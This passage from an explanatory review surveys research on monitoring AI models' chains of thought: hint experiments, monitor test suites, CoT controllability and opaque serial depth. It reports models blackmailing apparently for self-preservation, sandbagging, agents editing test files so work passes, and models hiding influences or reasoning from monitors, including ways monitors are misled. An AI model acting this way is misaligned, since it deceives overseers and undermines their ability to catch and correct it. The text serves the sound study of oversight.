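2. Estimate the effect from the selection runs, and keep the question only if the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate).
3. Calculate the monitor's score for that question from the scoring runs alone, provided that they also show a positive effect.
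4. Average the scores across questions, but report no result if fewer than 10% of the questions qualify.

For example, if the hinted answer appears in 12 of the 18 selection runs with the cue and 4 of the 18 without it, the effect is 0.44 with a standard error of about 0.15, so the question stays in. If the counts are 8 and 5, the effect is 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.16, so the question drops out.

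Cross-fit filtering overturned one of OpenAI's own results. On a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run, as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. With the filter, too few questions qualified from about step 600 onwards to report a score. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, and the old method had penalised the monitor for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

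Bürger and colleagues also use separate batches of 1,000 CoTs each and drop any effect of 0.08 or less. Another reason they give for dropping small effects is that a cue that moves the answer by one percentage point may only have decided between nearly tied answers, and a good summary of the reasoning could fairly leave it out.

Because OpenAI's filter drops weak effects, the tests provide no information about weak influences. With 18 selection runs on each side, an effect has to be roughly 0.2 to 0.3 to pass. The filter would almost always drop a bias that changed one hiring decision in fifty, even though such a bias could matter a great deal to a company that screens thousands of applicants.

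### Cutting, editing and resampling the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the CoT while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the answer depends on the text, changing the text should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. According to Young's summary, the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and compared 45,000 outputs. As the title indicates, the inserted text affected the outputs, but the models did not report its influence.

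An edit that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that a model could still reach the correct answer after researchers intervened on an important step, because other steps contained the same information. A model may also ignore text that a researcher wrote by hand because it fits the context poorly.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoid both problems by resampling. They have the model continue many times from a chosen sentence in the CoT, then compare the continuations that express a certain idea with those that don't. If the idea reappears later in the text, they resample until it no longer does. They tried this on a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Handwritten sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns barely changed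 how often the models chose blackmail. Similar sentences that the models had produced themselves had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

They also removed statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these was easy and made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A reader who believed the stated motive would therefore have misunderstood why the model acted, although a monitor would have been right to flag the text.

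Can a reader tell which steps matter? Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by comparing readers' judgements with measured importance. They had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems, then resampled 50 continuations from each point in the reasoning. The importance of a step is

A = Q − V

where V is the share of continuations from just before the step that end in the model's original answer, and Q is the same share from just after it. They call a step consequential if it shifts this share by more than 10 percentage points.

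The text of a reasoning step can be misleading. In one solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error and should check. The first check had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of steps in the main test were consequential, and language models acting as judges were poor at finding them from the text. Guessing scores about 0.02 on the scale used, and measurement noise limits even a perfect judge to roughly 0.6. Judges with special training scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and at most 0.10 on solutions that ended in a correct one. The best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of the limit.

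This matters most for a monitor that has to identify which of several stated reasons led to a decision. A monitor that only has to notice a plan to edit a test file doesn't need to know which sentence was decisive. A step with a low importance score can also still be useful. If a capable model can reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, no single step changes the odds of getting there, even though the solution logically requires some of the steps.

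Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a hint experiment, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 100 personal disputes. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. Adding a cue reduced this to 15%, because the cue had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began. Hint experiments may therefore often examine reasoning that has little effect on the answer.

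Text written under a hint can still influence the answer. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a small DeepSeek model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each CoT into a prompt that lacked the hint, then had the model continue 100 times. The more of the CoT they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the hint.

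The two results are compatible because Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while they resampled, and Macar and colleagues removed it. With the cue present, the reasoning was often redundant, but reasoning written under a cue could still push the model towards the same answer once the cue was removed. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". It is hard to monitor because the influence is spread over many small choices, each of which looks reasonable.

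### Tasks that need written reasoning

Most hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without writing anything, so its CoT may only justify an answer it has already reached. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made this objection in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and designed hints that a model could use only by working through several steps of arithmetic. According to Duzan and Stickland, cases of unacknowledged influence disappeared with these hints. Models instructed to evade a monitor succeeded only with detailed help or repeated attempts.

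METR reached a similar conclusion a month later, in August 2025, after giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) states that when a model needed a CoT to use the clue, the CoT "almost always" contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. Both results support the argument from necessity.

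Later experiments found weaker protection. Duzan and Stickland rewrote some of the passing remarks in their prompts as chains of facts. For example, the remark that an airline had underpaid its staff might become three statements: another company operated the airline, a contractor handled that company's ground services, and the contractor had withheld overtime pay. The researchers lengthened the chains until models could no longer follow them without written reasoning. On everyday choices, this raised the monitor's detection rate from 12% to 51%. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini.

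Stronger models also needed longer chains. Six links were enough for most of the models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. A task that forces one model to write down its reasoning may therefore not force its successor to.

The most direct challenge is an October 2026 medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues, in which a patient's sex influenced diagnoses that required a CoT, but the CoT didn't disclose that influence. The model had to choose among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. To measure a fact's influence, the researchers deleted the sentence containing it and compared the answers. A judge then read the CoTs. It counted a fact as disclosed only if the model had used it in the reasoning, since models often copy out the whole patient record before they start reasoning. For the patient's sex and for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", the monitorability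 scores were close to zero.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took a fact such as the patient's sex into account only at the last moment, in a single forward pass. They generated CoTs without the fact and found the point at which the model settled on an answer. They inserted the fact there, left the earlier reasoning unchanged, and asked for the diagnosis. The insertion produced only about 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it. This resembles the gradual nudging that Macar and colleagues observed.

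These results may differ from the 2025 results because of what the model had to reason about. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues used hints that required calculation, so the calculation appeared in the text. The patient's sex required no calculation and could simply bias the reasoning about other facts. This would fit the prediction by Bürger and colleagues, still untested, that monitoring works once a property takes enough consecutive forward passes. The results for the chains of facts fit that prediction less well, because following the chains took several steps of reasoning about the nudge itself, and the monitor still missed about half of the changed choices.

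If the prediction is right, a detailed plan for sabotage should be easier to detect than a bias that affects an otherwise honest decision. These experiments cannot show whether that is true, because they used harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters. They also needed about 5,000 hours of processor time in total, with about 2,000 CoTs for each case and condition. Repeating a task that many times would rarely be practical when each run takes an agent several hours, so this method is hard to apply to the long tasks on which serious sabotage seems most likely to require extended reasoning.

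## Test suites in which a monitor predicts what the model did

A planted hint lets researchers find out why a model changed its answer. Overseers more often want to know what an agent did, across many kinds of task, and checking that requires a broader set of tests. OpenAI published such a suite in December 2025 with its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The suite has 13 evaluations, which run in 24 environments (sets of tasks, some with tools). Some evaluations look for cheating, lying, bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A "neutral" group covers ordinary problem-solving in which the model does nothing wrong.

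The evaluations fall into three types based on how researchers establish the correct answer for the monitor. In intervention tests, such as the hint experiments, researchers plant a cue and check whether the monitor notices its influence on the model.

### Process tests and outcome-property tests

A process test uses a question that can be solved in only a few ways, which human experts list in advance. For example, one can find the landing speed of a ball that falls 20 metres by equating its energy at the top with its energy at the bottom, or by using the formula for constant acceleration. If the model gives the right speed, it presumably used one of these methods, and the monitor has to work out from the CoT which one.

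The real questions are much harder. One of the suite's process tests uses physics questions from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science problems. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran it on 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. The monitor names the theorems the model applied, and it succeeds if it finds all the theorems on at least one of the solution routes that experts listed. The test counts only questions the model answered correctly, because when the model answers wrongly, nobody knows whether it tried a listed route and made a mistake. The test therefore measures recall but not the true negative rate.

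The true label in a process test comes from the experts' list together with the correct answer. If a model finds a route that the experts overlooked, the test counts a miss against the monitor even when the CoT sets out the whole solution. Questions generated by a program can avoid this problem. For example, a question can give the rule "halve an even number; triple an odd number and add one" and ask how many steps it takes to get from 22 to 1. The sequence begins 11, 34, 17 and reaches 1 after 15 steps, and a model that counts the steps has to compute those numbers.

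An outcome-property test needs a property that researchers can check in the model's output. In the suite's impossible coding tasks, the model must write a program that passes a set of automatic tests, but the tests impose a limit on length or running time that no legitimate program should be able to meet. For one task, the reference solution is 1,317 characters long and the limit is 96. If every test passes at the end, the software labels the run as cheating, on the assumption that the model tampered with the tests or got around them some other way. The monitor has to predict that label. The calendar agent, which edited its test file, would be a positive case in this type of evaluation.

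Other properties need a judge. In an evaluation called Flaky Tools, the model gets a question about a chart, but the chart is missing. It can say so or answer as if it had seen the chart. In the version that Van Deventer and colleagues ran, a separate grader reads the final answer and labels it misleading or honest, and the monitor has to predict that label from the CoT without seeing the answer.

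### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's main result was that monitors reading the CoT did far better than monitors reading only actions and final outputs, in almost every setting. Extra reasoning time also helped monitors more when they could see the CoT. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap outside OpenAI. On eight tasks, a monitor of the small open model Ouro scored 36% from the actions alone, 72% from the CoT alone and 75% from both. These scores are upper limits on recall, so the gaps between them are more informative than the scores themselves.

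Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before answering, and OpenAI's monitors did better as the setting went up.

In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI had feared a worse result, partly because a model might learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards. It points out that these are only two data points and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

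To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. A larger network does more computation for every token, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations instead of the written text. OpenAI compared the models at equal capability, measured by average pass rate on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. In general, a smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor.

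A company that plans to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at high effort and get more readable reasoning for about the same capability. The smaller model has to write many more tokens, so the company would pay for more computation. Spending that extra computation on the large model would give slightly better answers but less monitorability. OpenAI calls what the company gives up by choosing the smaller model a monitorability tax. The estimate leaves out the longer wait for an answer, which matters for some products. It also rests on one training run per model, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

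The most reassuring of these findings, that most frontier reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so," is out of date for newer models. OpenAI based it on its own models of the time and three from other developers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. A given model may still be easier to monitor when it writes more, but a long output from a new model is no longer as informative as an equally long one from its predecessor. The result on reinforcement learning comes from two 2025 runs and may not hold for how current models are trained.

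Even in 2025, the average hid monitors' very poor results on Scruples, a test in which a user's suggestion pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgement. Van Deventer and colleagues found the same pattern in their 12 models, whose scores clustered near the bottom of the scale on Scruples and near the top on GPQA physics and a test about personalised advice. Tests with scores near the top can hardly rank today's models, although they would still show a sharp fall in a future one. Scores on Scruples are already too low to fall much further.

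### Cues that shape the reasoning and cues that shape only the answer

Some of this unevenness may come from the stage at which a cue affects the model's work. MonitorBench, another suite from 2026, varies this stage. In some tasks, the prompt contains an extra condition that the model has to take into account, for example when it judges a legal case. In others, the user suggests an answer, which is correct. According to Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the main result is that monitorability is lower when the cue mainly affects the final answer than when it shapes the reasoning that leads to it.

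Wang and colleagues, whose lead author also led MonitorBench, give figures for seven open models on tasks from that suite.

| | Tasks with an extra condition | Tasks with a guessed answer |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only monitor, range over seven open models | 92–100% | 13–95% |
| CoT-only monitor, average for Ouro | 99% | 56% |
| Action-only monitor, average for Ouro | 86% | 6% |

The bottom two rows show that the CoT helps the monitor more when the user supplies a guess than when the model has to apply a condition. The condition can usually be inferred from the model's final output, so a monitor could do fairly well without the reasoning. When the user supplies a guess, the output reveals almost nothing, and the CoT raises the monitor's score from 6% to 56%, which still leaves many cases undetected.

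The monitor misses even cues that strongly affect the answer. On the health questions, Ouro gave the right answer 3% of the time without the user's guess and 63% of the time with it, so the guess must have produced nearly all of the correct answers, yet the monitor scored only 55%. A model given an answer can write working that leads to it without mentioning where it came from, but it cannot easily leave out a condition, because the condition is part of the working.

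Misbehaviour could resemble either kind of task. An agent planning to steal data under several constraints has to reason about them, while an agent that has already decided to approve a colleague's code only needs to write a plausible review. Monitors would probably be much better at catching the theft, although neither suite tests this directly.

According to Wang and colleagues, MonitorBench also found that more capable models tended to be less monitorable, which fits what OpenAI later reported about Astra.

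### What a monitor's score reflects

A monitor's score can rise without the monitor getting better at reading the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues showed this with 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 very hard physics questions. The labels came from physicists and from a debate between two AI models, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. In the final set, 130 solutions were sound, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way.

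Eight monitor models read the solutions and predicted whether each contained an error. Their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It rose to 0.796 when the researchers also gave them the correct final answer.

Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, recall changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888, higher than the average monitor, but would have missed all 24 of these flawed solutions.

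The researchers then took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that those answers were correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor that was given no answer had identified the exact step where the solution went wrong. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the monitors passed the solution in 98 of these cases.

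False answers also misled the monitors about sound solutions. When given a false "correct" answer, they flagged 58 percentage points more of these solutions, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a valid intermediate step. Stronger monitors were misled too. With no answer to go on, Claude Fable 5 was the best monitor and flagged 83% of the faulty solutions, but it flagged only 19% when told that their answers were right.

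The 24 flawed but correct solutions are a small sample, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. The experiment with false answers is stronger evidence, since it changed only the information the monitor had about the result. However, the errors were unintentional mistakes in physics, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss deliberate sabotage.

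The same weakness could matter a great deal for agents. When the calendar agent edits the test file, the test passes, and a monitor that relies on the result will classify the run as a success. Anyone testing a monitor should therefore withhold the reference answer from it and report its recall separately for cases where the result looks fine.

### Wrong labels

Every score in a suite assumes that the labels are right. In 2026, outside researchers tested this assumption by rebuilding OpenAI's impossible coding tasks and running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on them. For the task with the 96-character limit, the model wrote a correct program of 93 characters. The software would still have labelled the run as cheating, and a monitor that correctly called it honest would have lost marks.

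The mistake comes from how the suite sets its length limits, which is to divide the length of a reference solution by a random factor, between 5 and 15 in the ordinary version. People write reference solutions to be readable, with long names and generous spacing, and a model trying to save characters can discard all of that. The running-time limits had the same flaw. In the version that also forbade cheating, 14 of 125 runs passed every test, and all 14 were genuine solutions.

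Tightening the limits creates a different problem. One task allowed 20 characters for a program whose reference solution had 456. The model decided the limit must be a typo, changed it to 2,000 in the test file, and wrote a program that met every other requirement. The instructions had told it not to modify the tests, so this probably counts as cheating, but it had no way to stop and ask. When the researchers relabelled the runs by hand and counted only hacks without a reasonable excuse, the monitor's score on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 percentage points.

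Other automatic rules also have gaps. A rule that counts any edit to the test file as cheating would miss a program that memorises the expected outputs. Careful human labelling helps, but even experts disagree. In the physics study, the human and AI labels matched 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. Where both identified a faulty step, it was the same step only about half the time. For now, the most practical approach is to check the positive cases by hand, which is feasible because there are usually few of them, and to publish the score under each reasonable definition of cheating.

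### Too few positive cases

Intervention tests also have the problem of few positive cases, because they can use only the questions on which the cue clearly changed the answer. The same outside researchers tried this with three DeepSeek models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, about a fifth of 90 competition mathematics problems qualified, about a sixth of 445 GPQA questions, and 3% to 5% of 500 problems from an easier mathematics set. The qualifying questions also differed between models, so two models' scores on the "same" test may come from largely different questions.

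Guan and colleagues at OpenAI partly address this problem with cross-fit filtering, which sets a minimum of 10% of the questions. For the other two types of test, they require at least three positive cases. These rules keep the least reliable numbers from being published, but they don't add any cases. With three positives, one extra miss lowers recall from 100% to 67%. There is also no agreed standard, and Xiong and colleagues use a cut-off of 5%.

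To avoid comparing models on different questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those on which the cue affected every version of the model they compared. That makes the comparison fair but the test even smaller. Another option is a fixed collection of labelled examples. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues assembled 3,010 examples, pairing misbehaviour with harmless behaviour, and found that 22 monitor models differed widely in reliability. Such a collection has plenty of positive cases and is useful for comparing monitors, but it cannot show whether next year's model will be harder to monitor, because its examples come from other models.

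The shortage of misbehavior to detect will probably get worse, since OpenAI expects better-aligned models to misbehave less often in tests. The neutral tests would still work, but OpenAI says it is an open question how well they predict real failures.

### Monitors that guess from the task

A monitor may also get the right verdict without learning anything from the CoT. In the falling ball example, a monitor that knows some physics could guess "conservation of energy" from the question alone. A process test has no harmless cases in which such a guess would be marked wrong. In the impossible coding tasks, a monitor that knew the limit was impossible and saw the tests pass could infer cheating without reading the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the benefit of seeing a model's reasoning depended heavily on whether the monitor could also see the prompt.

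OpenAI's comparison of monitor scopes answers much of this objection. If a monitor scores 0.6 from the actions alone and 0.9 with the CoT added, guesses based on the actions cannot explain the difference. For process tests, the natural baseline is a monitor that sees only the question, which Anwar and colleagues also use to define uplift. Xiong and colleagues also measure whether the model's answer depends on the text it wrote, which makes a high g-mean² less likely to reflect only surface features of the reasoning.

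### Tests that differ from real misbehaviour

Critics of the suite also argue that only outcome-property tests are very informative about whether an overseer could catch misbehaviour. On this view, intervention tests measure how well a model reports what affected its answer, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. OpenAI argues that intervention tests can reveal why a model's behaviour changed, which a check on the outcome cannot. This is a fair defence of intervention tests for sycophancy and bias, where the reason makes the behaviour objectionable. It is a weaker defence of process tests. A model has no incentive to hide which theorem it used, so a high score on those tests is poor evidence of how well a monitor would do when the model has an incentive to hide something.

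A model may also detect that it is being tested, since a missing chart or a 20-character limit is a strong clue. It might then behave better than usual, which would reduce the number of positive cases, or write its reasoning differently, so the score could rise or fall. OpenAI lists limited realism and growing "evaluation awareness" among the suite's weaknesses and has no fix for either. Scores also depend on how hard the tested model tries to evade monitoring. OpenAI concluded that Astra-class models could evade it, and based this largely on tests in which it told models to do so.

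One remedy would be to build a test set from real incidents. AI companies presumably hold many records of strong models behaving badly, but have commercial reasons to keep them private. A public database of user-submitted transcripts would be easier to start, though someone would have to verify the submissions.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which the written reasoning is known to mislead. Both human reviewers and leading models with carefully tuned instructions often did no better than chance on them. The tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so these results don't show how often monitoring fails in general, but they do provide a baseline for other methods, such as probes.

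## Capability tests that warn of erosion, and what drives them

Every test suite needs some misbehaviour for its monitors to find, and better-behaved models produce less of it. Evaluators can avoid this shortage by measuring whether a model could hide misbehaviour from a monitor if it had a reason to. The model could write a chain of thought that doesn't reveal the misbehaviour, or it could do the incriminating reasoning in its activations without writing it down. The calendar agent, for example, might write "tidying up the test data" while it works out how to cheat, or it might edit the test without comment.

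CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its CoT. Evaluators use it as a proxy for the ability to write a misleading CoT. No-CoT capability is the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without written reasoning. It indicates how much reasoning the model could leave out of its CoT. Evaluators can run both tests on a model that has never misbehaved. A high score doesn't show that the model hides anything, but low scores on both would make a CoT that shows no misbehavior better evidence that the model behaved well.

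### Controlling the chain of thought

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a public suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the model's reasoning. The problems include exam-style questions (from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE), tool-use exercises (BFCL) and repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified). The instruction might be to reason entirely in lower-case letters, add a given word to every sentence, or avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply.

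Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, though later models such as GPT-6 Astra score far higher. The thirteen models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain their low scores.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also used software to search for prompts that increased control. It found some, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

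The instructions differ in how much they resemble concealment. Writing in lower case hides nothing. Avoiding relevant words comes closer, but a model can obey that rule and still be easy to catch. If the calendar agent had to avoid the word "test", it might write, "I'll change the value the checking script looks for," and any competent monitor would understand. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal evaluation would test whether models that naturally pursue bad goals could control their reasoning to escape notice. It also says CoT-Control could overestimate or underestimate controllability, because models can control some features of their reasoning better than others.

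OpenAI calls the test a canary, meaning an early warning that models are learning to shape what they write. It began reporting the score in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In October, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than every model current at the time. Nobody had noticed because Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before CoT-Control existed. Cheng adds that even weaker Gemini models tend to have more control than OpenAI's models, which suggests that controllability depends on how a developer trains its models, not only on their general ability.

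### Why length matters

When OpenAI let models think for longer, they became less able to control their reasoning. Part of the reason may be arithmetic, since every extra sentence is another chance to break the rule. Suppose a model keeps to the instruction in 99% of its sentences, and its lapses are independent. It will produce a fully compliant CoT of 20 sentences with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

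and one of 200 sentences with probability

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If its successor solves the same problems in 20 sentences instead of 200, the score rises from 13% to 82%, even though the successor has no more control over any given sentence. To tell whether control itself has improved, an evaluator has to compare the two models on CoTs of similar length.

The same problem affects one of OpenAI's results about training. The controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, as often happens, length alone could explain much of the drop. In the example above, going from 20 sentences to 250 would cut the score tenfold.

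Fixing the length of the reasoning helps explain a change in the score, but an overseer also needs the score at the length the model writes in ordinary use. If a developer saves money by training a model to reason briefly, the model really can more easily keep a forbidden subject out of its reasoning.

### The no-CoT time horizon

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can hide that reasoning from a monitor without disguising it. Evaluators measure this ability by making the model answer immediately, but a score such as "40% of the problems" means little to anyone who hasn't seen the problems. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it expresses difficulty as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, for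 agents that were free to reason.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt applied METR's method to easy math problems that models had to answer immediately. He is interested in scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, and he considers the ability to reason opaquely a key risk factor for it.

The method has three steps. Researchers first give each problem a human time, by timing skilled people or by estimating how long they would take. They then run the model on every problem, allowing no text before the answer, because even a few words could serve as working memory. Finally, they fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve

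P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model answers 150 problems without writing any reasoning, 30 at each of five lengths.

| Time a person needs | Solved, out of 30 | Solved if the model had memorised 10 of each 30 |
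|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 24 | 26 |
| 1 minute | 20 | about 23 |
| 2 minutes | 15 | 20 |
| 4 minutes | 10 | about 17 |
| 8 minutes | 6 | 14 |

The middle column fits the curve exactly, with β = 1 and a horizon of 2 minutes. The last column shows the effect of contamination if a third of the problems and their answers had appeared in the training data. The model could recall those answers and would solve the rest at its usual rate. The curve would then cross 50% at about 6 minutes, three times the true horizon, even though the model could not reason any better.

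Recalling memorized answers raises scores most on long problems, which the model would otherwise usually fail. Using newly written problems, or familiar ones with the numbers changed, reduces this risk. This precaution matters less when the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, because the CoT can show whether it worked out the answer or recalled it.

With a horizon of 2 minutes, the calendar agent could still replace one date, which takes a person seconds, but it might be unable to hide a flaw across a dozen files. This comparison is rough, because skill at arithmetic may not carry over to planning sabotage. The 50% point is also a poor safety limit, because the model in the example still solves a fifth of the problems that take a person 8 minutes, and an agent that runs thousands of times may need to succeed only once.

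The time a task takes a person also doesn't distinguish long work from deep work, which needs many steps that must be done in order. Adding 64 numbers is long but shallow. A person does 63 additions in a row, but a network can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 32 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in six rounds. The argument that models must write down hard reasoning depends on depth, so researchers have tried to measure depth directly.

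### Opaque serial depth

Counting a network's layers gives only a rough idea of how much step-by-step computation it can do between written words, because a layer in one design may do far more than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure that doesn't depend on what counts as a layer in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations, each needing the result of the one before, between one piece of readable text and the next.

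Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. Operations that run in parallel count as one step. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. In the second, each unit multiplies each of its four inputs by a number (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output needs one step of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

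Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers calculate the depth of a circuit they know and use it as an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this limit rises from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, only a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times as many parameters. Doubling the prompt length adds just 20 steps to the larger model's limit.

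Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a result in complexity theory to connect this measure to the argument from necessity. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently in sequence can't be solved in a few sequential steps, even with vast parallel computation. One of them is a standard form of planning, in which an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. This result gives reason to expect models to write out some of their reasoning when planning is difficult. However, it applies to problems that grow without limit, and doesn't establish how difficult planning must be before this happens in any actual model.

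Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule for when text counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce it from pretraining on material that people can understand, its tokens must keep the meanings they had there, and developers must not have changed the model to treat them as another kind of data. For an ordinary Transformer, their version of the depth is roughly

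depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. This figure isn't comparable with those for Gemma above, because the two teams allow different basic operations. Estimates can also vary with how strictly researchers read the definition and how hard they look for a shallower circuit. To reduce that variation, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both figures calculated in the same way.

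An ordinary Transformer performs this computation once per written token. Two other designs can do more of it before writing a token. With recurrent depth, a looped model passes the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. In fully latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of writing intermediate tokens, and repeats this until it answers. Researchers call each of these unwritten steps a latent thought.

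| Design, using the same 60 layers | Computation between readable words | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | One pass | 4,920 |
| Recurrent depth, all layers run four times | Four passes | 19,680 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 latent thoughts | 1,000 passes | 4.9 million |

No open-weight model that writes an ordinary CoT has a depth above 17,000 on this measure. Depth has grown slowly for years because developers get more sequential computation by letting models write more. Looping could speed up this growth, though it doesn't have to, because a developer can add loops without adding parameters. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 ordinary layers once, and even a doubling would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

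A looped model still writes reasoning that a monitor can read. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang found that the CoT of Ouro, a small looped model, doubled a monitor's score. The concern is how much the model can compute between one word and the next. Latent reasoning is more drastic, since its depth grows with every thought and the monitor sees only the question and the answer. An agent that stored activations as a private memory and consulted them in later jobs would have no fixed limit on its depth.

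The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied it to a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many steps. The model's depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma if the intermediate drafts and the data passed along with them count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

Depth can also stay the same while monitoring gets harder. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, R1-Zero's mixture of languages would count as readable because its tokens came from ordinary pretraining. Researchers have trained models to compress several steps of written reasoning into one forward pass, which makes more of the reasoning opaque without adding depth. Conversely, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because of some long but very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

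They accept this insensitivity to training because it lets developers calculate depth before they train anything. A time horizon or a controllability score can be measured only after a company has paid for training, when changing the design is much harder. Developers have good reason to measure both depth and the time horizon, because depth limits how much opaque reasoning a design allows, while the time horizon estimates how much of it a particular model has learned to do.

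### Hint tests on latent reasoning

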